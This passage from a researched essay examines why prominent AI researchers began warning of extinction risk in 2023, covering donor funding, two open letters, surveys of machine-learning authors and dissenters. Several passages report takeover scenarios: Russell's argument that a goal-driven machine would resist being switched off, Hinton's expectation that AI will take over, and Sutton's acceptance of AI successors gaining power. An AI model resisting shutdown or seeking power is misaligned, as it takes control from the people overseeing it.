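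The likeliest route for outside influence is Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. Hinton told Digital Watch that Grosse was among the frightened people he talked to around March, that they encouraged him to go public, and that he then decided to leave Google. The Irish Times' *Why ‘godfather’ of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out* (2023), a profile that first ran in the Financial Times, credits an unnamed academic colleague, who may well be Grosse, with convincing him to speak out. By October Hinton was telling Toronto students to work on AI safety, and he named Sutskever, Grosse and David Duvenaud, another Toronto professor, as top researchers who already did.

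Donors had spent years trying to produce worried colleagues like Grosse, and if their money helped to make him one, philanthropy would deserve some credit for Hinton's speaking out. Hinton doesn't say how Grosse came to be worried, and in the interviews where he explains his resignation he mentions no grant from an effective altruist donor to himself or his group. These omissions prove little, and the funders' records for Toronto would be better evidence. Without them, a philanthropic influence on Hinton is possible but has been neither demonstrated nor ruled out.

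Some evidence suggests that money didn't influence Hinton directly. He and his two students sold their company to Google for $44 million in 2013, and he then divided his time between Google and the university. Bengio also told The Irish Times that Hinton moved from Carnegie Mellon University to Canada in 1987 partly because much of his funding came from the American military.

Hinton's online course alarmed David Krueger and helped make him one of the young researchers who were worried about AI years before Hinton was.

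Hinton's contact with Bengio is less clear. Bengio says that they reached similar conclusions without talking to each other, but he also told The Irish Times that he had seen Hinton's resignation coming. The two remarks could both be true if the men talked only after each had made up his mind, or if Bengio, who had known Hinton for decades, simply guessed.

Existential-risk organisations gave Hinton a platform, but only after he had spoken out. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk organised his Cambridge lecture on 25 May 2023 with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the university's engineering department. The next evening, the entrepreneurship programme at King's College, where Hinton had been an undergraduate, hosted an interview with him (King's E-Lab's *A Conversation with the Godfather of AI* (2023)). Both events came more than three weeks after news of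 his resignation, so neither can have caused it. They did help his argument reach more people, including Bengio, who later drew on the lecture.

### Why he left when he did

Hinton's fear alone doesn't explain why he spoke publicly when he did. He gave Lazarus three reasons for leaving Google. At 75, he was finding it harder to remember the details that technical work requires. He wanted to say good things about Google, which would be more credible if he no longer worked there. He also wanted to stop censoring himself. He has since said that he had decided to retire at 75 anyway, and that he "didn't just leave in order to talk about the dangers".

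Hinton happened to turn 75 on 6 December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release. If he had been 60, he might have stayed at Google for years and raised his fears inside the company, as was his habit. In 2018, more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter objecting to the company's work for the American military. Hinton didn't sign, but he spoke to Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, and later said that Brin was "a bit upset about it too" and that Google wasn't pursuing the work. Bengio told The Irish Times that Hinton "could have stayed at Google and spoken out" but was too loyal to do so.

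The same loyalty explains why Hinton complained on Twitter, after the New York Times published its interview, that Metz had implied he left in order to criticise Google. "Google has acted very responsibly," he wrote, in a post that the Brazilian technology site Manual do Usuário reproduced. In his view, Google had been careful with its chatbots until Microsoft put OpenAI's technology on the market, and competition then left it little choice.

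Hinton's absence from the pause letter doesn't show a lack of concern. He was still at Google when it came out, and he didn't think a pause was possible. "If they paused in the West, China wouldn't pause," he told Lazarus. The extinction statement contained no call to stop work, and by the time it appeared he had left Google and was free to sign.

The new systems probably explain most of Hinton's concern, while his age, his savings and his colleagues' encouragement explain much of when he spoke out. An equally frightened mid-career researcher with a mortgage and a team to protect might have stayed quiet.

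### What he has said since

Hinton's view has stayed much the same. In October 2023 he told the Toronto audience that his best guess was that digital intelligences "will take over", and that he hoped he was wrong. At 76, he told an interviewer that he had had an "epiphany" the year before, when he realised that AI models could act as "hive minds" that share what they learn (Today in the Markets). In June 2025 he gave a lecture in Bristol called *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (University of Bristol, *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*), the same title he had used in Toronto.

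Hinton's emphasis has shifted a little. In a later interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said things changed "for the general population when ChatGPT came out", but changed for him when he realised what was special about digital intelligence. Chatbots feature more in the 2023 accounts. Rothman wrote that the more Hinton used ChatGPT, the more uneasy he became, and Hinton told Lazarus that PaLM had shocked him. A scientist may prefer to remember being convinced by his own reasoning rather than by a product that millions of people were trying. The earlier accounts are closer to the events and probably more accurate about the joke.

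His proposals for dealing with the danger have changed more. In 2023 he said he wished he had a simple solution to push, but didn't. In a University of Toronto interview, *The Godfather in Conversation*, he said that people might be able to keep the machines "caring much more about people than they care about themselves", then added, "But maybe not". By 2025 he had turned this hope into a proposal that engineers give AI something like maternal instincts (TMTPost, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*).

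The idea comes from the exception Hinton had mentioned to Khatchadourian ten years earlier. If a baby can control its mother only because biology makes her care about it, then people will need machines that care about them in a similar way. The idea has the same weakness as Russell's remedy, since engineers would have to train the instinct into the machine and then check whether the machine had it. Evolution also took millions of years and many failures to produce maternal care, while Hinton said in 2023 that machines might be smarter than people in as little as five years.

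At the same 2025 event, the interviewer asked whether Hinton's work had helped to push humanity into a dangerous future. "If I hadn't been around, things might have been delayed a week or two," he said, so he didn't feel that guilty. That estimate seems far too low for someone who spent decades recruiting students to an idea that most of the field dismissed. He had given Lazarus a version of this argument in 2023, but called it "the standard excuse".

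Hinton has asked doubters nearly the same question since 2015. On the podcast *Big Technology*, he asked for a single example of something dumber controlling something smarter, according to Mind Revolution's *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*.

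## The pause letter and the extinction statement: who organised them and who paid

Most professors could not get a warning into the New York Times on their own, as Hinton could. The pause letter and the extinction statement let hundreds of them take a public position at once, and donation-funded nonprofits organised both. If philanthropy influenced academics' public statements in 2023, its influence should be easiest to see here.

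### The pause letter

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter after consulting AI experts, including Bengio and Russell, and the heads of several AI nonprofits. Other signatories heard about it only when they were asked to sign, according to the institute. Brownell (2023) reported in *Doom, Inc*, an investigation for the Canadian business site The Logic, that Bengio also asked Richard Sutton, another Canadian pioneer of AI, to sign, and that Sutton refused.

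The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for much more than a six-month halt. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key companies, with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies didn't agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. With so many demands, most signatories could probably find one they disliked, and the institute admitted that some had hedged after signing.

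The footnotes draw on both rival explanations for the warnings of 2023, because the worries came largely from a literature that donors had partly supported, while the urgency came from GPT-4. The institute cited twelve works as evidence that AI poses profound risks. These include Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Russell's *Human Compatible*, but also a well-known paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues about the harms of large language models. The institute cited only two works as evidence that current systems were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a study of early experiments with the same model.

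By 31 March the institute had counted more than 1,500 professors and 1,800 chief executives among the signatories. The total is now 31,810. These figures are rough because someone shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready, and pranksters added people who had never signed. The institute then improved its checks, but it vouched only for the names at the top of the list. The professors could be from any subject.

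Signing also did not imply a fear of extinction. Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, told Brownell that he signed because he worried about job losses and about technology companies taking people's data without consent.

### Twenty-two words

The extinction statement was deliberately short. Hendrycks told Roose that the Center for AI Safety wanted to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies, and that "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. Hinton, who thought a pause was hopeless, could sign the statement without contradicting himself.

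David Krueger, the student who had argued with Bengio on the Montreal mailing list and was an assistant professor at Cambridge by 2023, says the statement was his idea. He made this claim to Canadian parliamentarians and in *Diary of a Doomer*, his memoir of arguing about AI risk. He recalls in the memoir that virtually everyone he talked to at first mocked him or accused him of fear-mongering, and that this decade of arguments ended with leading experts signing the statement.

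Hendrycks confirmed the claim on the day of release, writing on Twitter that Krueger had first proposed the statement, according to a CNN report carried by the television station KTVZ. The claim looks solid because Hendrycks had a motive to keep the credit for his own organisation. His centre also contributed by hosting the statement, checking the signatures and dealing with the press.

Donors seem to have had nothing to do with Krueger's own fear of extinction, but the organisation that turned his proposal into front-page news depended heavily on their money.

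### Gathering the names

Roose reported that the organisers first showed the extinction statement to a few eminent researchers, including Hinton, and that it then reached several of the big AI laboratories, where some employees signed. The Center for AI Safety confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, and so avoided the fake names that had embarrassed the Future of Life Institute.

The institute helped to recruit. In late May its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, emailed Brena with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". Tegmark wrote that it was essential to "mainstream and legitimize debate about AI's most severe risks". Dario Amodei, once Open Philanthropy's scientific adviser, was by then chief executive of Anthropic.

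Brena thought about it and declined. "I stayed with the feeling that something was off about this one," he told Brownell. He thought the idea that AI would wipe out humanity had a weak scientific basis, and he found the comparison with pandemics manipulative so soon after COVID-19.

The subject line was accurate, since all three men did sign, but it shows how the organisers used the standing of the first signatories to win over others. The names could reassure a professor who was already worried that he was in good company. They could also affect a professor who had hardly considered the question, who might sign because he didn't want to be on the opposite side from the two most cited people in his field. The more signatures came from people like the second professor, the weaker the list is as evidence of how many experts were concerned. Brena's refusal shows that the famous names didn't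 sway everyone, but he is one man, and he had already retired, so he had less to gain from pleasing anybody.

A 2024 copy of the Center for AI Safety's list shows about 190 names before the reader expands it, and roughly half are professors. These professors include philosophers, lawyers and a climate scientist as well as computer scientists, so fewer are AI professors.

### Where the money came from

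Brownell reported that the two organisations behind the letters shared a significant donor, Open Philanthropy. Brena, who had signed one letter and declined to sign the other, hadn't known this and thought the links deserved more scrutiny. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* lists six grants to the institute, which Good Ventures dates between August 2015 and 2020. The grants to the Center for AI Safety began later and were much larger.

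| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1,186,000 | Research grants to other people |
| March 2016 | Future of Life Institute | $100,000 | General support |
| May 2017 | Future of Life Institute | $100,000 | General support |
| June 2018 | Future of Life Institute | $250,000 | General support |
| October 2019 | Future of Life Institute | $100,000 | General support |
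| 2020 | Future of Life Institute | $176,000 | General support |
| November 2022 | Center for AI Safety | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | Center for AI Safety | $1,433,000 | Philosophy fellowship, workshop and prizes |
| April 2023 | Center for AI Safety | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | Center for AI Safety | $1,866,559 | Exit grant |

The institute received about $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy in all, most of it for the 2015 research programme. The last grant, for educational materials on AI risk, came three years before the pause letter. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, told Brownell that it had received nothing from Open Philanthropy since 2020 and was not affiliated with effective altruism. The grant records support his claim about the funding. In 2016, while it was still funding the institute, Open Philanthropy praised its past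 work but recorded reservations about its plans.

The institute's other rich donors included Musk, who gave his $10 million in 2015 and signed the pause letter, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Brownell calls both men's gifts significant but gives no figure for Buterin's. Philanthropy therefore deserves a good deal of credit for the pause letter, but Open Philanthropy deserves little of it. The movement's ideas may have mattered more than its money, given the books cited in the letter's footnotes.

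The extinction statement fits the EA-funding explanation much better. Before it came out, Open Philanthropy had awarded the Center for AI Safety about $10.6 million within six months. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* dates the first of these grants to November 2022. ChatGPT came out at the very end of that month, so the donor had almost certainly decided to support the centre before then. Good Ventures records the February grant, and Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* records the one in April, a month before the statement.

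The $10.6 million also supported the centre's research, its fellowships and a computing cluster for other researchers, so it should not be treated as the price of the statement. Publishing a sentence and emailing a few hundred people costs little by comparison. The grants had paid for an organisation that already had staff, contacts and some reputation when Krueger came up with the idea.

He could have taken the idea elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute had a large network and was happy to recruit for the statement, so something similar would probably have appeared without the centre. But the institute had just asked the big laboratories to stop their most important work, and their chief executives might have been slower to sign a statement it hosted. The centre's grants may therefore have mattered more for getting the executives' signatures than the professors'.

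Some of the donors also signed the statement, including Buterin, Moskovitz (listed as chief executive of Asana, his software company) and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who later backed Bengio's LawZero. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the centre an "exit grant" to cover about a year of operations, so the statement's success evidently didn't guarantee further support.

### Why speaking together is cheaper

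Krueger attributes the earlier silence to AI researchers treating extinction as taboo. He traced the taboo's origins in a New Scientist comment published between the two letters, Krueger (2023), *Facing AI extinction*. The field had gone through several cycles of hype and disappointment. By 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and had turned to narrower tasks such as autonomous driving. When people outside the field raised the danger, researchers dismissed them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction. In Krueger's experience, the researchers often did not know the arguments.

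He adds that no safe experiment can establish whether an AI system will kill everyone. This makes the subject awkward for scientists, who earn respect by testing things. A researcher who raised it risked looking like a crank. Krueger told the parliamentarians that the resulting silence had set back public discussion by years.

A joint statement can break such a silence without changing anyone's mind about AI. Suppose 100 professors are privately worried, and each will speak publicly only if sure that at least 20 others will too (these numbers are invented). Nobody goes first, and each of them sees 99 silent colleagues and concludes that hardly anyone else is worried. If an organiser then asks each of them privately and promises to publish only if enough people agree, all 100 sign.

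Hendrycks seems to have thought something like this was going on. He told Roose it was a "very common misconception", even among AI researchers, that only a handful of people had such fears. The subject line of Tegmark's email gave recipients the information that the professors in the example lack. Hinton's name would also count for far more than an ordinary signature, because it is hard to call a signatory ignorant of AI when Hinton has signed the same sentence. The strict checks on signatures mattered too, because a list with fake names wouldn't reassure anyone.

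The taboo may have been weaker than Krueger suggests. Russell had been warning about AI since 2014 and gained a research centre as a result. Krueger himself talked about extinction at every opportunity and still became a professor at Cambridge. Speaking out was also much easier by the time of the extinction statement, because more than 1,500 professors had signed the pause letter two months earlier, which asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization".

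Some researchers, like Bengio before 2022, also stayed silent simply because they weren't very worried. Outsiders couldn't tell them from researchers who were afraid to speak. The taboo probably mattered most to students and junior academics, whose careers depend on what senior colleagues think of them, and least to tenured professors.

### Who had already spoken

The extinction statement cannot have caused the most famous warnings, because they came before it. Hinton's interviews with CBS and the New York Times came out weeks earlier, and the statement benefited much more from his support than he did. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had also called for regulation at a Senate hearing before he signed.

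The pause letter can't have prompted Hinton to speak out either, since he recorded the CBS interview three weeks before the letter came out. The colleagues who encouraged him to go public also made it easier for him to speak, but they did so in conversation and didn't need a nonprofit to do it.

There is a stronger case that the letter prompted Bengio to speak out, because signing it was his first prominent warning of this kind. But he was already worried enough for the institute to consult him on the text, and a researcher of his standing could have published a warning at any time. The letter most likely gave him an occasion to speak and determined when he did. He told Brownell by email that he regarded signing and promoting such letters as essential to protecting democracy and humanity, that he was not affiliated with either organisation, and that he did not identify as an effective altruist.

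### The less famous signatories

The letters could have made more difference to academics whom newspapers were not already contacting. An assistant professor who wrote a blog post about extinction in 2023 would have had few readers outside the field. The joint statement gave such people a wider audience, whether or not it made them more willing to speak.

The change is clearest among employees of the AI companies. Roose noted that few people at the leading laboratories had signed the pause letter. Two months later, the heads of three of those laboratories signed the extinction statement, as did many of their researchers. They may have become more worried, but the more obvious difference is that the statement didn't call for them to stop their own work. Many academics had already signed the letter in March, so the statement probably added less to what they were willing to say in public.

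Colleagues also seem to have mattered. Of the roughly 190 names displayed in the 2024 copy of the list, 14 belong to faculty at the University of Toronto, where Hinton, Grosse and Duvenaud all worked. Only two belong to professors in Montreal, one of them Bengio. Large EA grants don't explain the difference, since Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to Mila seems to have led to no cluster of signatures there. Perhaps somebody in Toronto asked others in the department to sign. The displayed names are only part of the list, though, and the centre chose which ones to put first, so this is weak evidence at best.

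A better test would be to count how many signatories had received EA money before they signed, but the centre's press release doesn't include that figure. The grants to Russell, Bengio and Hendrycks's centre are well documented. Tegmark and Aguirre led an institute that Open Philanthropy had funded, and Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor on the list, had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. These people are easy to spot because they are prominent. A proper count would mean matching several hundred names against the records of several funders, and would still miss a professor whose student had a fellowship.

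Even a complete count would be hard to interpret, because donors look for people who already share their concerns, as Open Philanthropy did with Russell. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, told Brownell he thought abundant EA funding had a more gradual influence, affecting whether junior researchers entered the field and what they chose to study. "Academics are always craving funding," he said. If he is right, the grants influenced who was available to sign in 2023 as well as who felt able to sign.

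### The October paper

In late October 2023, shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit, Bengio and Hinton signed a third text, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. More than 20 academics signed it, as Hemmadi (2023) reported in *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety*. The signatories included Krueger, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

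"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" combines the subject of the extinction statement with detailed demands like those in the pause letter. It warns that people could lose control of autonomous AI systems and that this could lead to extinction, but it also discusses inequality and crime. It calls on companies and other funders of AI to spend at least a third of their AI budgets on safety and ethics. Bengio and Hinton had previously argued for as much as half. The paper also calls on governments to track who uses large amounts of computing power, license exceptionally capable systems, and make companies liable for preventable harm.

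The paper has only two dozen names, compared with 31,810 signatures, but it is better evidence of concern because academics who co-write a paper have to defend its arguments to colleagues. A person can sign one sentence and mean very little by it, as Schneier did. Gillian Hadfield of Toronto and Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia had both signed the extinction statement and also co-wrote the paper. For them at least, signing the statement in May was more than a favour to famous colleagues.

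## The rest of the field: surveys and researchers who were not persuaded

The people who signed warnings in 2023 volunteered their opinions. Most AI researchers did not, although nearly all had seen the same chatbots. If new capabilities were enough to make an expert fear catastrophe, that fear should have spread through the whole field that year, and researchers who received donors' money should have become worried if the money was enough.

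### Four surveys of machine-learning authors

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has surveyed authors from leading machine-learning conferences four times. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker linked to Jaan Tallinn, paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The best measure of the field's opinion was therefore partly funded by the same philanthropy whose influence is in question.

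Survey respondents estimate when *high-level machine intelligence* will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. The term means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and report the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

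| Fielded | Respondents | Response rate | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence by | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Mean chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% | – |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% | 14% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% | 9% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% (reworded question) | 18.3% (reworded question) |

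"Extremely bad" is the worst of five outcomes on the survey form, which gives human extinction as an example. The 2016 median comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). AI Impacts published the fourth survey only in September 2026, and its figures here come from a press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

The middle two surveys allow a before-and-after comparison, because the 2022 survey closed about four months before the release of ChatGPT and the next one opened after GPT-4 and both open letters had come out.

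### The date moved much more than the danger

Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which surveyed AI researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence moved by one year. In the next fourteen months it moved thirteen years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and Grace and colleagues found that a change this large was very unlikely to be chance. The shift looks like a field-wide reaction to new capabilities.

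Google announced PaLM in April 2022, with examples of the model explaining jokes, yet researchers surveyed that summer still expected to wait until about 2060 for human-level AI. Hinton worked at Google, but most of the field could only read about PaLM, and that seems to have changed few minds. Unlike PaLM, ChatGPT was open for them to try.

Researchers' estimates of danger did not rise after the shock of new capabilities. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. From 2022 to 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. So in the year when Hinton and Bengio became alarmed, their colleagues on average became slightly less worried. The mean probability of an extremely good outcome also fell a little. Perhaps daily use of a chatbot that makes things up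 had made both extremes harder to imagine.

The surveys reached different people each time, so a change in the average might reflect a change in who answered. AI Impacts recruited from two conferences in 2022 and from six venues in 2023. But the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences had opinions very similar to the others', so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the results.

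The survey question asks respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and to say how good or bad that will be "in the long run". A researcher who now expects it thirteen years sooner need not change her answer, unless she thinks the extra years would have made the technology safer. As an invented example, suppose she gives a 5% chance of catastrophe once such machines exist, and raises the chance that they arrive within 24 years from 30% to 50%. Her estimate of the risk in that period rises from 1.5% to 2.5%, but her survey answer stays at 5%.

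Bengio might have answered in much the same way. He already accepted in 2019 that such a machine would be hard to control, and he later became alarmed by how soon he expected one. Concern could therefore have risen while the 5% figure stayed flat, because concern here includes the belief that the risk calls for action now.

Answers to questions about the present also changed little. In 2022, 68% of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more, and in 2023 the figure was 70%. After the pause letter had made the subject famous, AI Impacts asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. About 35% preferred slower progress, including only 5% who preferred "much slower", while 39% preferred faster progress. A majority in both years, 59% in 2022 and 55% in 2023, thought that people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost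 entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

The typical respondent's timeline also moved less than Bengio's. In 2023 the field's even-odds date was still 24 years away, while his range was 5 to 20 years. This gap may explain some of the difference in alarm.

### The December 2024 survey

The fourth survey seems to break the pattern. Portfolio reports a median 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. The date also moved again, to 2042.

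This comparison uses a direct question about the probability that future AI advances will cause extinction or severe disempowerment, not the question about five outcomes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that when AI Impacts asked the direct question in 2023, 1,321 people answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean therefore rose only to 18.3%, while the median doubled.

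Much of the doubling comes from respondents' preference for round numbers. People asked for a small probability tend to answer 5% or 10% and rarely 7%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a small share of answers changes. In 2023, about 47% of those who answered one of the three versions of the extinction question gave at least 10%. In December 2024, 51% did. That increase of four or five percentage points was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

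The rise in concern was small, but it came with a shorter timeline. It may mean that concern follows capabilities with a delay, as it did for Bengio, who took a winter and a spring to adjust. It may also reflect a change in who replied, since the response rate fell from 15% to 10%. Another survey would help settle the question. Support for a slowdown did not grow overall. In December 2024, 34% of respondents wanted faster progress and 34% wanted slower, although the share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

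The newest figures are also the weakest. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, and nearly four in ten wanted to slow the most advanced systems. That is slightly more than in 2024, but the sample is small and Cybernews worded its questions differently.

### Wording

In 2023, respondents gave a mean probability of 9% to an "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" outcome and 16.2% to extinction or disempowerment, which is nearly the same event. The first question was conditional on high-level machine intelligence existing, so if anything its mean should have been higher. But respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which leaves less for the last one on the list.

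A second version of the extinction question covered only extinction caused by human inability to control advanced AI. This can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, yet 51% of the people who got this version gave at least a 10% chance, against 47% for the general one. A concrete story about losing control seems to make extinction feel more probable.

The forecast dates also depend on wording. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents how likely the machines were by given years, and the other half when the machines would reach given likelihoods. In 2023 the first group put even odds 34 years away, and the second put them 17 years away. But even the longer wait was shorter than the combined estimate of 37 years from 2022, so wording alone does not explain the shift towards earlier dates. The estimates of danger have no similar margin against the effects of wording.

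Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the gap is so large. The date for occupations was 2136 in the 2016 survey and 2164 in the 2022 survey, so on this measure the field grew more sceptical before ChatGPT and much less sceptical afterwards.

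Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the extinction question and linked the interest in such risks to effective altruism. It is right to question how much a number like 5% can mean. Most people can't easily distinguish a 5% chance from a 0.5% chance, and asking only about extinction suggests to respondents that it is worth asking about. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers showed college graduates examples of unlikely events before asking about extinction from AI, and the answers fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. Machine-learning researchers work with probabilities and may give steadier answers, but the 5% is still not a reliable measurement.

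The risks people raise unprompted are a better guide to their concern. Portfolio describes a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry in answer to an open question. In AI Impacts' 2023 list of scenarios, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. In December 2024, 43% to 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. A researcher can therefore give extinction a 10% probability when asked in a survey and still worry mainly about deepfakes.

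### Who answered

In 2023, 85% of the researchers contacted did not take part in the survey. If people worried about AI were more likely to respond, the results overstate how common that worry is. For example, if 47% of respondents put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and non-respondents were half as likely to do so, the true share of everyone contacted would be about 27%.

AI Impacts tried to prevent self-selection. It paid participants $50 for a survey that took a median of 16 minutes, and its invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which suggests the sample was not full of activists. A self-selected group would probably answer more like the audience at a public event on existential risk at Harvard, whose median answer before the event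 began was around 50%, ten times the median of the 2023 survey.

There may also be a bias in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of experts may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, because people who expect little from AI are less likely to make a career of it. Researchers at the leading companies have been publishing less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from, so its December 2024 sample probably has too few of them.

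A bias that stays the same from year to year matters less here, because it distorts the level of worry but not how it changes. The underrepresentation of senior academics is a bigger problem, since researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely as others to respond. But seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes, so it doesn't by itself explain why Hinton and Bengio became alarmed.

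### What changed before ChatGPT

One opinion did shift a great deal during the years of grants and outreach. The share of respondents who wanted more priority for AI safety research rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% by the summer of 2022, and has since risen slightly to 72%. The first two samples were small (167 people in 2016 and 263 in 2022), but a 19-point gap is too large to put down to chance.

AI Impacts also summarised Russell's argument, from his 2014 essay on Edge, that an advanced machine gives you exactly what you ask for, not what you want. It asked respondents whether the argument pointed at an important problem. Respondents in 2022 rated the problem as more important and harder than those in 2016 had. Fifty-four per cent of the 2023 group called it very important or among the most important in the field. The group still didn't think it more valuable to work on today than other problems,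 and Bengio had held the same position when he read Russell in draft.

This is the best evidence in the surveys for the influence of philanthropy, because donors spent those six years trying to make safety a normal subject in machine learning. It isn't proof, because neural networks were also spreading through society and scandals about biased software were making researchers think about harm. A respondent who wants more "safety research" may have any of these in mind. AI Impacts tested the effect of bias concerns in 2023 by adding an example about bias for half of the respondents, which made no difference.

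Over the same period the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe stayed at 5%, where it had been in 2016, before Open Philanthropy's large grant to Russell's centre. A different team, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, repeated the survey in 2019 with 524 researchers and found a median of 2% (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). So philanthropy may have raised the standing of safety work without much raising researchers' estimates of the danger. Despite three years of progress and outreach, the 49 people who answered both the 2016 and 2019 surveys moved their expected date for high-level machine intelligence later, from 2062 to 2076.

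Survey respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. The arguments may have persuaded them, as the philanthropic account requires, or they may have thought more about the risk because they already found AI frightening.

### LeCun and Sutton

Survey averages don't explain why any individual researcher stayed calm. LeCun is the obvious case to examine, because his career was so close to Hinton's and Bengio's and he knew the arguments. In 2019 he debated Russell in a long public exchange on Facebook that Bengio joined. Russell argued that a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. LeCun replied, in effect, that an engineer would have to be remarkably stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.

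That year he also published an article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in Scientific American, arguing that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They wrote that evolution gave social animals that drive, and a machine would not have it unless somebody put it there. This misses part of Russell's argument, which doesn't depend on a drive to dominate. LeCun's stronger reply is that designers can change the goal, test the system and add constraints as they go, as engineers did with aircraft.

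His other reason is that he thinks a system trained to predict text lacks a model of the physical world and can't plan properly, so progress in chatbots is weak evidence of how close human-level AI is. The example of the teenager who learns to drive in twenty hours is part of this argument. LeCun found the releases that shortened Bengio's timeline impressive, but he thought they were based on the wrong approach to human-level AI.

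LeCun remained calm about AI risk after he left Meta at the end of 2025, which suggests that his view did not depend on his employer's interests. Meta gave its models away, so rules against dangerous models would have hurt it more than companies that kept theirs private. LeCun's new company builds systems with the kind of world model he thinks language models lack. This gives him a commercial interest in the claim that language models are a dead end, though he was making that claim well before he started the company.

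Richard Sutton, who declined when Bengio asked him to sign the pause letter, is a more unusual dissenter. He helped found reinforcement learning and shared the 2024 Turing Award for it with Andrew Barto. Short timelines can't have surprised him, because in January 2015 he gave even odds that human-level AI would arrive by 2040, a forecast most of the field has only recently approached. He made the forecast in a talk at the Future of Life Institute's donor-funded conference in Puerto Rico, where he met the community worried about AI risk.

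Sutton accepts much of the argument that frightens Hinton. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that humanity has no single authority that could decide to stop, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not halt at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power. He concludes that digital successors are inevitable and recommends that people think of them as something like their children. He gave a talk on the same theme in Shanghai in 2023.

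Sutton and Hinton therefore agree on much of the forecast but disagree about whether that future would be bad. No chatbot could settle that disagreement, and more reading about control probably couldn't either, since Sutton doesn't regard human control as the thing to protect. People like him are hard to identify in the surveys, because someone who expects machines to take over peacefully might class that as severe disempowerment or as an extremely good outcome.

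He also told Patel that language models are the wrong path, because they imitate what people have written and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions. LeCun and Sutton both discount the chatbots for related reasons, and both had held their theories for years before ChatGPT came out.

### Cho, Pineau and Precup

Kyunghyun Cho is the closest thing to a controlled comparison with Bengio. He was a postdoctoral researcher in Bengio's laboratory and co-wrote the 2014 paper with him that introduced attention. He was there around the time of Krueger's mailing-list argument and probably saw some of it. In an interview with VentureBeat shortly after the extinction statement, Cho said he was disappointed by the talk of extinction, which he thought crowded out other subjects. He respected Hinton and Bengio, but objected to the idea of the heroic scientist whose warnings everyone must heed.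 He has also worked for the biotechnology company Genentech, where the benefits of AI are part of the daily work.

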